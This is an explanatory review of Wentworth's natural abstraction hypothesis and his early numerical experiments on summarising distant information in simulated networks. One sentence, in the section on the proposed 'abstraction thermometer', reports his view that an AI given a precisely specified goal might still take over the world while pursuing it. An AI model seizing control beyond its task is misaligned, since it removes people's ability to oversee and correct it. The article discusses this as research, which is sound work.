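# Early numerical experiments on the natural abstraction hypothesis, 2020 to 2022

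## The hypothesis and what had to be computed

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a small summary can capture most of what matters about a physical system from far away, that human concepts such as "tree", "gear" and "temperature" are summaries of this kind, and that very different minds learn the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), set it out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He planned to spend at least six months building tools to test it, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund.

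His interest came from alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the states of quantum fields, so anyone who wants a machine to serve human values has to translate between human concepts and whatever the machine has learned. If the hypothesis is true, a trained system will learn roughly the same concepts as people, and researchers can specify those concepts precisely and look for them inside the system.

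### Three claims

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary of much lower dimension than the system, which means, roughly, that the summary takes far fewer numbers to write down. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners, from brains to neural networks, acquire and use approximately the same summaries.

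Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims that need real-world tests, and he proposed a type of experiment for each of the three parts. He called convergence a more mathematical claim. Ideally, someone would prove theorems about which learners acquire which summaries, though experiments would probably have to show which theorems to aim for. However, when Filan (2022) asked him to restate the hypothesis a year later, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said his own mathematics supported the claim about information far away. It did not yet address which range of agents convergence covers.

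He argued for abstractability from the success of science. Billions of variables could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. A commenter under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that the social sciences are a notable exception, and that human values look more like what those sciences study than like sleds. The objection doesn't affect the case for abstractability in much of physics, but it weakens the case for human values, where alignment needs abstractability most.

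Convergence is a claim about a learner's internal structure, so testing it requires examining that structure. Another commenter asked whether matching predictions and recommendations would be evidence of convergence. Wentworth said no, because two systems can give identical outputs with very different structures inside. He gave Filan the extreme example of a system that could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally, even though everything in between looks like noise. Wentworth did not know exactly which learners the claim covers, but he thought the answer involved limited computing power and evolution, defined broadly enough to include the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks.

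Several readers doubted that there is a single set of concepts to converge on. One noted that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently even though human brains are nearly identical. This reader distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that small summaries work well, from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one natural set exists. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, whose spatial concepts differ so much from those of modern sailors that each group struggles to understand the other. Wentworth replied that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to snow without being snow. On his view, people's needs and values affect which natural abstractions they use, but not which ones exist.

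That reply works only if the options really are discrete, which is a claim beyond the original three. Wentworth supported it partly by analogy with clustering algorithms, which tend to find the same few groupings in a set of points and differ only slightly on the details. He also pointed to how fast people learn words. An infant who sees an apple and hears its name needs only one or two examples. Wentworth told Filan that if every way of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples were possible, the infant would need something like two to the power of a million examples. The argument is convincing that something must narrow the options beforehand, but it does not show that relevance at a distance is what narrows them.

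### A game of telephone

Defining "relevant far away" precisely takes a few standard tools of probability, which a small example can introduce. Ann tosses two fair coins and whispers to Bob only whether they matched. Bob mishears one time in ten. He whispers what he heard to Carol, who also mishears one time in ten, and the message continues down a line of people.

This example can be drawn as a Bayes net, with an arrow from each coin to Bob, from Bob to Carol, and so on. A Bayes net is a directed graph without cycles in which each variable depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) plus independent noise. Here, Bob's parents are the two coins, Carol's only parent is Bob, and the noise is the mishearing.

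Anyone who knows what Bob heard gains nothing by also learning how the coins fell, if the aim is to predict what Carol heard. In symbols,

P(Carol | Bob, coins) = P(Carol | Bob).

The coins and Carol are conditionally independent given Bob. This makes Bob a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two parts of a system so that they are independent once the set is known. In the August 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth pictured a blanket as a cut through the graph. His physical example was a box that someone closes and later opens.

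Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. The uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), so the mutual information between the coins and Bob is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. Two mishearings cancel, so Carol gets the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and her mutual information with the coins is 0.32 bits. For the tenth listener, it is less than a hundredth of a bit. Each person in the line is a Markov blanket between the coins and everyone further along. Mutual information with the coins can never increase from one nested blanket to the next, but it can stay constant. If nobody misheard, the full bit would reach the end of a line of any length.

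### Information at a distance

Wentworth gave the central definition in a post of March 2020 that opens with the question *Why is abstraction useful?* Let X be some part of a system, a single variable or a whole block of them. Count certain other variables as near X and everything else as far away. A summary f(X) then has to keep whatever in X bears on the far-away variables, so that for every far-away Y

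P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

X and Y are then independent given f(X). Equivalently, f(X) has exactly as much mutual information with Y as X does, so the rest of X can be discarded without losing information about Y. f(X) retains the information at a distance.

For Ann's coins, f is either "matched" or "did not match". This reduces four equally likely outcomes to two, and a full record of the tosses would not predict what any listener hears better than this one bit does.

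Keeping all of X always satisfies the condition, so the aim is to find the smallest summary that does. One always exists in principle, because each value x can be mapped to the entire distribution P(Y | X = x), so that two values of X share a summary exactly when they lead to the same predictions. With two coins there are only two such distributions, but with a realistic block of matter they are far too large to write out. The practical problem is to find a compact f that keeps the same information about Y.

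Wentworth also chose to average over the variables near X, so a summary keeps only what still matters after averaging, rather than everything that might matter in some possible case. For example, someone who types "4+3" into a computer and wants to predict what the screen will show can average over the likely voltages in the wires near any given wire. With averaging, the summary depends on which chunk of the system one starts from. In the coin example, the first coin alone carries no information about Bob after averaging over the second, because a match is equally likely whichever way the first coin fell, but the two coins together carry 0.53 bits.

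Wentworth told Filan that a nested sequence of Markov blankets defines what "far away" means, so distance need not be physical. He said that different sequences can lead in different directions and to different summaries. Filan's example was a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that each beam would carry its own abstraction. The March 2020 post also gives a version of the definition for planning, in which f(X) must predict the effects of interventions on the system as well as what an observer will see. The computation Wentworth published in 2021 dealt with prediction.

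### A gas and a resistor

Wentworth's standard illustration was a gas in a closed box. One mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ particles, each with three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so its exact state takes some 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Let X be that state now, and let Y be any ordinary measurement much later. Each collision between particles magnifies any uncertainty about their starting positions and velocities. This chaos eventually makes nearly all the initial detail useless for predicting Y, but it does not affect the total energy U, the number of particles N or the volume V, because these stay constant. Chaos later caused the linear methods he started with to fail.

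So f(X) = (U, N, V) replaces 10²⁴ numbers with three, which are enough to calculate the gas's temperature and pressure without knowing where any particular atom started. For a gas of single atoms, the temperature is T = 2U/(3Nk), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, then gives the pressure as P = 2U/(3V).

One commenter on the April 2021 post pointed out that, even with enough dimensions for the ideal gas law, a forecaster could gain a little more information by checking for wind currents in the box. The commenter thought it was better to ask how much information each additional dimension adds, and whether that amount drops sharply at some point. That seems right for any system whose conserved quantities are not known in advance. Someone then has to choose a cut-off for what counts as "low-dimensional".

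For a resistor, "far away" means elsewhere in the circuit instead of later in time. An electrical engineer ignores the shape of the wire and the positions of its molecules and writes V = IR, where V is now the voltage across the component, I the current through it and R its resistance. This works because, given that summary, the molecular motions in the resistor are independent of those in a distant part of the circuit. Noise in the material between them wipes out any other information about those motions. This summary also fails in some edge cases, and a commenter expected that an evolutionary algorithm designing circuits in a faithful simulation would exploit them.

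### How the idea took shape

Wentworth had started from a looser definition. In *What is Abstraction?*, from December 2019, he took a detailed model of a system and a set of queries about it, and defined the abstract model as exactly the information needed to answer the queries. His examples already included the gas, as well as a street map of New York. He recognized that if one can choose the queries to suit the map, anything counts as a map of anything. To avoid this, he looked for "natural abstractions", large sets of queries that can all be answered with roughly the same information, and he regarded these as a property of the world being modelled. The March 2020 definition removes much of the freedom to choose queries, since they must be about everything far away, though someone still has to decide what counts as far.

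Both posts belong to *Abstraction 2020*, a series Wentworth wrote toward a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He first discussed learning systems in *Alignment By Default* in August 2020. He observed that neural networks trained for prediction often represent "tree" simply, as one neuron or one direction in activation space. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest would predict just as well but contain nothing so easy to find. He attributed the difference to limited capacity. The air between a tree and an observer obscures the exact positions of the tree's molecules, and a system that cannot represent every detail does well to represent only the information that reaches the observer.

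From this he guessed that there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and about a 10% chance that AI would become aligned by that route without any special method. Nobody had computed what the summary of a tree should be, so the evidence that the network's "tree" matched a natural abstraction was that people recognised trees.

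Wentworth also presented the work in talks. In an undated notice of an early one, *Abstraction talk*, he said it covered more ground than any single post, including a few things he had not yet written up. In May 2021, at Topos Institute's workshop on applied category theory and AI safety, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, he argued that alien minds with similar data would probably use most everyday human abstractions.

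In each of these illustrations, physicists or engineers had already found the right summary, whether energy and volume or resistance. Testing the hypothesis required a program that could find f from a low-level system and all its variables, without being given the summary. The brute-force method is to integrate over all the noise variables between X and Y, which Wentworth judged intractable for any reasonably complex simulation. The first step of his project was therefore to find practical algorithms for computing summaries.

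## The three proposed experiments

In April 2021 Wentworth proposed a type of experiment for each of the three claims. To test abstractability, he would measure the size of the summaries in a realistic simulation. To test human-compatibility, he would check whether people recognise those summaries. To test convergence, he would train a learner and look for the summaries inside it. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes each experiment in only a sentence, but Wentworth's definitions and his answers to readers fill in much of the procedure.

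### Measuring the size of a summary

The abstractability experiment starts with a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of a realistic system. The experimenter picks a chunk X and other chunks Y far from it, then computes the smallest summary f(X) that predicts Y as well as all of X does. The system abstracts well if the dimension of f(X) is far smaller than that of X and stays small when the experimenter takes a larger chunk, but not if it grows in step with X. The claim is about most physical systems, so the result for a single system could not refute it and would do little to establish it.

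When a reader offered to help with modelling, Wentworth suggested a concrete version. It uses a finite-element model, which divides objects into many small pieces and calculates how the pieces push and pull on one another. Here "far away" means later in time. Let x₀ be the positions and momenta of all the pieces at the start, and x_T the same quantities at the end. The experimenter computes the Jacobian,

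J = ∂x_T / ∂x₀,

a matrix that records how much each final number changes when each initial number changes slightly.

If each initial number has an independent Gaussian uncertainty with variance σ², and the uncertainty stays small, the final state is also Gaussian, with covariance σ²JJᵀ. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits J into separate channels, each linking one direction in the initial state to one direction in the final state. Each channel's singular value measures how strongly a change passes through it. The summary needs only the channels whose singular values are well above zero. A model with 1,000 pieces has 6,000 positions and momenta, so finding only a few dozen such channels would be good evidence that it abstracts well.

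Wentworth set two conditions. The system must not be chaotic, because J describes only small uncertainties. The objects also should not all be perfectly rigid, because a few numbers obviously describe a rigid body's motion, so the result would not be surprising.

### Checking whether people recognise it

The human-compatibility experiment tests whether the same summaries, from the same simulation, match things people have concepts for. In the finite-element version, Wentworth predicted that each important direction in the initial state would correspond to one object, with nonzero entries only for the positions and momenta of that object's pieces. The calculation would then have sorted the pieces into objects by itself. Directions that mixed pieces of several objects would usually count against the claim. The exception is identical objects, which have equal singular values, so an SVD can return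 any mixture of the two.

Realism matters more in the human-compatibility experiment than in the abstractability experiment, because people have no concepts for regions of a random network. Wentworth therefore could not have tested human-compatibility on the random network he analysed later that month.

He wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people use. One reader objected that science would then take little effort, because people would already have the right concepts, and suggested that only a subset of natural abstractions are human ones. That weaker reading allows for summaries that nobody recognises, but both readings require every human concept to have a matching summary. A concept without one would also be worse for alignment than an unrecognised summary, because researchers could not use the method to specify that concept for a machine.

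Recognising a summary is also different from being able to write it down. Wentworth's example was the DNA sequences typical of trees. They hold too much information for anyone to keep in mind, but people can still refer to them and learn about them.

The summaries would not have to include human values themselves, as Wentworth noted in a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a December 2021 review of the evidence. He explained that his earlier estimate of 70% was the probability both that the hypothesis was true and that the things people care about were natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures.

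### Looking inside a learner

To test convergence, the experimenter trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then examines its internal structure. Wentworth suggested adding sensors and actuators to the physical simulation and training a controller to use them. The experimenter would check whether the controller's internal data structures match the directions from the SVD, then repeat the test with other sensors, architectures and training methods. Finding approximately the same summaries in many differently built learners would support convergence, while finding that learners perform well without those summaries would count against it.

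An invented example illustrates the difference between a pass and a fail. A hundred identical taps, each open or shut at random, drain into one tank. A neural network is given the tap settings and must predict how fast the tank fills, whether an overflow alarm rings, and how brightly a lamp powered by the outflow shines. All three depend only on how many taps are open. The full settings take 100 bits to record, while the count carries about 4.4 bits, so the count is the known abstraction.

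If the network predicts all three almost perfectly, the experimenter compares its internal activity when only the first fifty taps are open with its activity when only the last fifty are. The network passes if, at some stage before the outputs, the two settings produce nearly the same activity, and the same holds for other settings with equal numbers of open taps. The activity at that stage then reflects how many taps are open but not which ones.

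A network that fails the test might instead keep ten subtotals, one for each group of ten taps, and add them up separately for each prediction. Its outputs would be just as good, but no earlier stage would hold only the count. A pass would apply to only one network, and showing convergence would require the same result from learners of many designs.

### Two missing algorithms

In April 2021 nobody could run these experiments on realistic systems, because two algorithms were missing. One would take a simulation and compute its summaries. The first two experiments depend on it directly, and the third needs it unless the summaries are obvious, as they are for a row of taps. Wentworth needed it to work on a reasonable variety of realistic systems, but at first it did not have to be fully general or arbitrarily precise. He already had a method for linear systems, which he described in *Computing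 Natural Abstractions* later that month.

The other algorithm would efficiently check whether a trained learner had learned a particular abstraction. The tap example shows why this is hard. A detector that can add up ten subtotals will find the count in the failing network too, and even in the raw tap settings before any learning has happened. A useful detector must therefore distinguish what the learner has computed from what the detector computes itself.

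Building a detector also requires knowing what format to look for. In August 2022, sixteen months after announcing the project, Wentworth still had no detector. He returned to the problem in *The Pragmascope Idea*, where a commenter argued that the hypothesis guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the trained network. Running the network on its original data would certainly bring that information out, but in no more readable a form than it went in. Wentworth replied that his mathematics did point to a relatively convenient format, but that it was not yet clear how to match its variables to the parts of a neural network.

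### From training runs to a thermometer

Once he had both algorithms, Wentworth planned to alternate between experiments and theory. He would train various learners in various environments and see which abstractions each one acquired. He would then build a model that fitted the results, derive new tests from it, and repeat. He hoped to prove theorems for some cases and use experiments to explore the rest. One reader advised testing the cases covered by theorems as well, since a failure there would reveal a mistake.

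Wentworth was not sure what the theorems should say. One lead was "modular variation of goals", the idea that learners develop separate, reusable parts when their goals keep changing but share the same sub-goals. He said the details were sparse and was not certain this was the right direction.

The end goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would provably learn every learnable abstraction in an environment from a fairly general class and present them in a standard, readable form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to apply it to the real world and see whether people recognised the output.

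*The Pragmascope Idea* explains the comparison with a thermometer. Temperature is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch, across a very wide range of objects. The corresponding regularity for abstractions would be that different learners acquire summaries from the same set. Wentworth's 2022 version of the device, which he named a pragmascope, would take as input a trained learner and perhaps its environment. He did not yet know what data structure it should produce.

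Some readers thought such a tool would be powerful enough to be dangerous. One noted that much of science consists of finding the right abstractions, so a practical algorithm that found them all would be close to a superintelligent scientist. Another worried that it would speed up AI development. Wentworth doubted that it would cause a sudden jump in the performance of ordinary machine learning. He was more interested in the possibility of specifying human concepts exactly, so that an AI with the goal of putting a strawberry on a plate would really do that. He did not think this would make the AI safe, because it might still take over the world in the process.

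The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant to Wentworth for the project. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and guest manager that round, called the work very exciting but did not expect it to change his mind much about whether AI would turn out aligned by default. He would have supported the grant based on Wentworth's past work alone.

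### What would count as success

A later reviewer complained that the original post did not explain what would count as success or failure. Another reader asked what software and how much computing power Wentworth would use. Wentworth replied that he would post those details later, since the code would take much less time than the theory.

The nearest he came to pass criteria was a list of four expected observations in *The Pragmascope Idea*:

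- Many kinds of learner trained on the same data acquire subsets of the same summaries.
- Two learners with the same summaries can accurately predict the same things on new data from the same source.
- People recognise the summaries when they inspect them.
- A learner predicts well where the device shows that it has the relevant concept, and badly where the device shows that it does not.

The last of these is the hardest to satisfy, because a learner that predicts well without the supposedly necessary concept would contradict it. The first is much easier to satisfy, because two learners with no summaries in common could both hold subsets of the same large set. None of the four includes a threshold.

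Thresholds matter because the size of a summary depends on how much error the experimenter tolerates. The commenter who raised the example of wind currents in a box of gas also doubted that Wentworth's definition would produce small summaries, because it requires independence but does not penalise using a hundred nearly redundant dimensions where one would do almost as well. Another reader gave an example from ecology, where two dimensions capture about 80% of the variation in roughly eight characteristics of plant species, but there is no obvious reason to stop at two.

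Wentworth later published a small calculation that bears on this, in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (2023). He placed two clusters of particles at random in two separate cubes and asked how many numbers about one cluster are needed to predict its gravitational pull on the other. More precisely, he computed the potential at each particle y of the second cluster,

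φ(y) = −Σᵢ 1/|y − xᵢ|,

where the xᵢ are the positions of the particles in the first. He then took the Jacobian of all these potentials with respect to those positions. His code has 500 particles in the first cluster and 450 in the second, so there could be up to 450 nonzero singular values.

The singular values fell in a staircase. A handful of components reduced the relative error to about e⁻², or 14%. Further components added little until there were enough to reach the next step down, and after about 120 only numerical error remained. The number of components needed therefore ranges from a handful to about 120, depending on the precision required, but the flat stretches are natural places to stop. This partly answers the objection, for one system at one distance. The Jacobian also describes only small changes around one arrangement of the particles, so a low count does not prove that a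 single small summary works for every arrangement.

### One set of concepts, or many

Tolerating error also makes it harder to argue that all minds will converge on the same concepts. As one reader pointed out, the best lossy compression of some data, unlike the best exact compression, depends on what someone wants from the data. Two learners limited to rough summaries might reasonably keep different information.

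*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* credits John Maxwell with the distinction between useful and unique abstractions. Maxwell thought that competing schools within a science were evidence against unique abstractions. Both versions of the hypothesis predict small summaries, so measuring a summary's size cannot distinguish them, but comparing the internals of different learners might. Maxwell was still optimistic about alignment, because an AI that learned many useful abstractions would probably learn the human ones too, and he expected the total to be small enough to search. He considered the detector the most promising part of the project, because if abstractions are not unique, someone has to check which of the AI's concepts match human ones.

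Another reader tried to reconcile the two versions by proposing that the complete summary is unique apart from relabelling, but that each learner acquires only the parts relevant to its senses and interests. The uniqueness claim is correct for exact summaries once X and the far-away variables are fixed, because there is only one way to group the values of X by the predictions they lead to. With approximate summaries, several different groupings may work almost equally well.

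Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are approximately discrete would also have to hold for these approximate summaries. The staircase supports this only weakly, because it concerns a summary's size, not its contents. He also expected the data to outweigh differences in learners' starting assumptions over an extremely wide range. The convergence experiment could test that directly by training learners with very different starting assumptions on the same data.

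### Building in the answer

One reader of Wentworth's September 2021 progress update asked how anyone could tell whether human-like structures in the results came from an objective process or from the bias of the person who created both the simulated world and the system that perceives it. The reader added that the mathematics is also a human product.

Wentworth said these were the right questions. He answered that most of the key ideas do not involve an observer. He regarded information at a distance as a property of the universe, like the conservation of energy. Aliens might do physics in a radically different way, but energy conservation would still be implicit in their predictions, and those predictions would be true in any notation.

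This is a good defence of the definition, but the experiments also depend on choices the definition doesn't cover. Someone who glues simulated pieces together into a block has already decided that the block is an object, and the count is the right summary in the tap world because the designer made every tap identical. Wentworth's condition that the simulated objects should not all be rigid rules out the most obvious case. A stronger safeguard would be to simulate the physics at a level where nobody has specified any objects, and to fix the detector before seeing what the learner has learned.

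## The linear-Gaussian network experiment of 2021

Wentworth's first test of abstractability used a large random network in which every variable is normally distributed and every influence is a weighted sum. He published it in April 2021 in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, two or three weeks after running it. He ran it before he announced the project, and for months he had expected it to work. He had already presented all the ideas in a talk in December 2020.

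Wentworth chose a linear-Gaussian network because it reduces the problem of computing a summary to standard matrix operations. For an arbitrary Bayes net, computing a summary directly is #P-hard, which computer scientists believe is even harder than NP-hard. He thought the linear-Gaussian approximation should be good for any system with smooth dynamics and little noise. He pictured a solid object in a heat bath, whose small chunks push and pull on one another elastically while thermal noise jostles them.

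### Building the network

Wentworth used a Delaunay triangulation for the graph. This joins scattered points in a plane into triangles so that the circle through any triangle's corners has no other point inside it. Each point represents a variable, and each edge represents an arrow between two variables. The network had about 50,000 variables. If they fill a square, the square is roughly 220 variables across, so most pairs of variables are far apart, like most pairs of things in physical space.

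Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own noise:

Xⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼXᵢ + εⱼ,

where i runs over the parents of j. Wentworth drew every weight wᵢⱼ at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3, and gave all the noise terms εⱼ the same distribution. He did not report the variance of the noise or how he decided which way each arrow points.

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. In a linear-Gaussian network, it can be calculated from the weights and noise variances without simulation. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010) set out the rule in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*. A trek is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable and end at the two variables of interest. Each trek contributes the product of the weights along both paths and the noise variance of the starting variable, and the covariance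 is the sum of these contributions over all treks. Two variables therefore have zero covariance if they have no common ancestor, counting each variable as one of its own ancestors.

Wentworth then picked three neighbourhoods at random, each with about 110 variables (109 in neighbourhood 1 and 129 in neighbourhood 2). He wanted to know how many numbers are needed to summarise neighbourhood 1 while keeping all the information relevant to each of the other two.

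### One shared number gives rank one

He took the matrix of covariances between two neighbourhoods, with one row for each variable in the first and one column for each variable in the second. He then applied an SVD and counted the nonzero singular values. A small example shows why this count measures the size of the summary.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have two variables each, and the only thing they share is a single number Z with variance 1:

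X₁ = Z + noise, X₂ = Z + noise,
Y₁ = Z + noise, Y₂ = 2Z + noise.

The four noise terms are independent, so they contribute nothing to the covariances between X and Y. X₁ and X₂ each have covariance 1 with Y₁ and 2 with Y₂, so both rows of the matrix are (1, 2). Its singular values are √10 (about 3.16) and zero, so its rank is one.

The covariance matrix would still have rank one if the neighbourhoods had more variables. Each covariance is the weight of Z in one variable times its weight in the other, so every row is a multiple of the same row. If the neighbourhoods shared two independent numbers, the matrix would be the sum of two such matrices and would normally have rank two. In a Gaussian system, the rank equals the number of summary variables needed to predict one neighbourhood from the other.

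The SVD also returns a pair of singular vectors for each singular value. In the example, the vector for the first neighbourhood gives equal weight to X₁ and X₂. Wentworth took these vectors as the weights for the summary variables, so the summary here would be X₁ + X₂.

### The singular values

A 109-by-129 matrix of covariances can have up to 109 nonzero singular values. These are the ten largest from each of Wentworth's two comparisons, rounded and shown with their ratios to the largest in each list.

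| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Ratio | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 × 10⁵ | 1 | 7.50 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.88 × 10¹⁰ | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.51 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.03 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,239 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 2.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.53 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 5.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.102 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
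| 8 | 4.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0180 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 9 | 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The computer stored these numbers to about 16 significant digits. Wentworth said that calculations like an SVD often lose half the digits, so he usually trusted a singular value only if it was more than about 10⁻⁸ times the largest. This puts the cut-off at 0.006 for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, and at 7,500 for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. Three values in each list exceed the cut-off. Wentworth concluded that the first list had at most seven nonzero values and the second at most eight, and that both probably had about three.

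Seven and eight may be more accurate. An SVD normally finds each singular value with an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest value, multiplied by a modest factor that depends on the size of the matrix. The last two or three values in each list are at about that level and close together, as rounding errors would be. The seventh value for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 is about 10,000 times larger than the eighth, so it is probably real, unless there were errors earlier, when Wentworth computed the covariances.

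The exact rank could be higher still. Sullivant and colleagues proved that it is at most the smallest number of variables that block every trek between the two sets, counting a variable twice if it has to block paths on both sides. They also proved that the rank equals this number for all but a negligible set of weights, and random normal weights have zero probability of falling in that set. The exact rank therefore depends only on the graph. In one of their examples, every trek passes through a single "choke point", so the rank is one. Two distant patches of a triangulation are unlikely to have a choke point between them, and blocking every trek might take dozens of variables, depending on the directions of the arrows.

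Wentworth's result is best read as a very steep fall in the singular values, since nobody measured the exact rank. The fall is probably steep because long chains of random weights stretch a few directions far more than the rest. This is still a form of abstractability, since a practical summary doesn't have to be perfect. But judging abstractability this way depends on a cut-off, and therefore on whether the singular values measure the right thing.

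### The same summary from two places

Wentworth next checked whether neighbourhood 1 has the same summary for both distant neighbourhoods. Each singular vector gives a weight to each of the 109 variables in neighbourhood 1. He compared neighbourhood 1 with neighbourhood 2 and then with neighbourhood 3, and correlated the two resulting sets of weights. For the first two singular vectors, the correlation was about 0.996. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest were noise.

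By his count, two of the three summary variables were therefore almost identical whichever distant neighbourhood he used. He thought the hypothesis predicted exactly this. If each distant place needed its own summary of neighbourhood 1, a learner would have to store a great many summaries, and learners in different places would have little in common.

All these numbers come from one run of his script. Wentworth wrote that other runs usually looked similar, though sometimes the summary had two, four or five dimensions instead of three, and sometimes more or fewer directions matched. The main failures came when the script happened to pick neighbourhoods that overlapped or were very close together. He didn't say how many runs he had made. His talk slides, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, show the same leading singular values, so they don't provide a second example.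 One slide has the label "1-2 vs 2-3", which suggests he also compared two summaries of neighbourhood 2, but the slides give no correlations for them.

### Is the summary just the edge?

A neighbourhood should have a small summary that works everywhere, if only for the unremarkable reason that any influence between its interior and the rest of the network has to pass through the variables on its edge. Wentworth noted that these variables should form a Markov blanket, and so summarise the whole neighbourhood for any distant observer.

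But the edge is too large to explain Wentworth's result. On a regular triangular grid, 91 variables lie within five steps of a central one, and 30 of them are on the edge. Within six steps there are 127, with 36 on the edge. His neighbourhoods were about this size, and even his cautious counts gave summaries of only seven or eight variables.

He also tested the explanation directly by increasing the radius of a neighbourhood around a fixed centre. In the typical run he plotted, the number of edge variables grew while the number of summary variables stayed flat. This is the most informative of his checks, because abstractability requires the summary to stay small as the chunk of the system grows.

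The outermost layer is not always a Markov blanket. If a variable inside the neighbourhood and one outside it are both parents of the same edge variable, knowing the edge variable makes them dependent, just as two independent coin flips become dependent once you know whether they matched. Using an edge two layers deep solves the problem, makes the blanket larger and strengthens Wentworth's point.

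More seriously, Wentworth did not say whether he also enlarged the distant neighbourhood as the first one grew. If it stayed the same size, the exact rank had to level off eventually, because the rank of a matrix cannot exceed the smaller of its two dimensions. But that limit would be about 110, so it doesn't explain why the count was flat at such a low level.

In a comment, Wentworth guessed that a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem explained the flat count. The theorem describes when a fixed-size summary is enough for any amount of data. Wentworth spent part of the following months generalising it. A reader thought the summary size was unlikely to stay constant in two or three dimensions.

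### Graphs where nothing is far away

Wentworth recognised that the result might depend on his choice of graph. Mathematicians more often study Erdős–Rényi graphs, which link every pair of points with the same small probability, wherever they are. In these graphs, even the most distant points are only a few steps apart. With 50,000 variables and an average of six links each, two variables are typically about ln 50,000 / ln 6, or six, steps apart.

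He did not expect systems like this to abstract well. He also considered them poor models of the physical world, where influences usually travel through intermediate variables. The closest real examples he named were social networks and the networks that regulate a cell's biochemistry, but even these have many more local clusters than an Erdős–Rényi graph.

When Wentworth tried these graphs anyway, they worked "surprisingly well". The summaries had 10 or 12 variables instead of two to four, still far fewer than 110. However, the summaries for different distant neighbourhoods matched only some of the time. This is a substantial failure, because even a small summary is much less useful as a shared concept if it changes with every observer. The mismatch also supports the idea that distance contributes to the result, though Wentworth gave no singular values or correlations for these graphs.

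Another reader pointed out that separate streams of information cannot cross each other with one dimension of space and one of time, and asked whether Wentworth had checked two or three dimensions of space. Wentworth answered that Erdős–Rényi graphs naturally fit into spaces of quite high dimension, so lower-dimensional graphs should work at least as well. This is a reasonable guess, but he did not report a run on a three-dimensional graph. His answer also covers only the size of the summary, because the Erdős–Rényi summaries matched so unreliably.

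### Were the weights at a critical point?

Wentworth also worried about his choice of weight strength. If the weights are small enough, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and if they are large enough, the whole system has one giant principal component, a single pattern in which everything moves together. He said that both regimes abstract well "in a boring-and-obvious way". He had chosen a variance of 2/3 to put the system right at the boundary between them, and he argued that if it abstracts well there, it should abstract well everywhere.

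He did not explain how he located the boundary, and a rough calculation that is not in his post casts doubt on it. A planar graph with n points has at most 3n − 6 edges, and a triangulation comes close to that limit. Each edge gives one variable one parent, so the variables have just under three parents on average. The weights are independent with mean zero, so on average the parents' contributions to the variance simply add up. If the parents have a mean variance of v and the noise has variance 1, the mean variance of the child is

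3 × ⅔ × v + 1 = 2v + 1.

The mean variance therefore roughly doubles with each step along the arrows. It would stop multiplying only if the weights had a variance of about 1/3, half of what Wentworth used.

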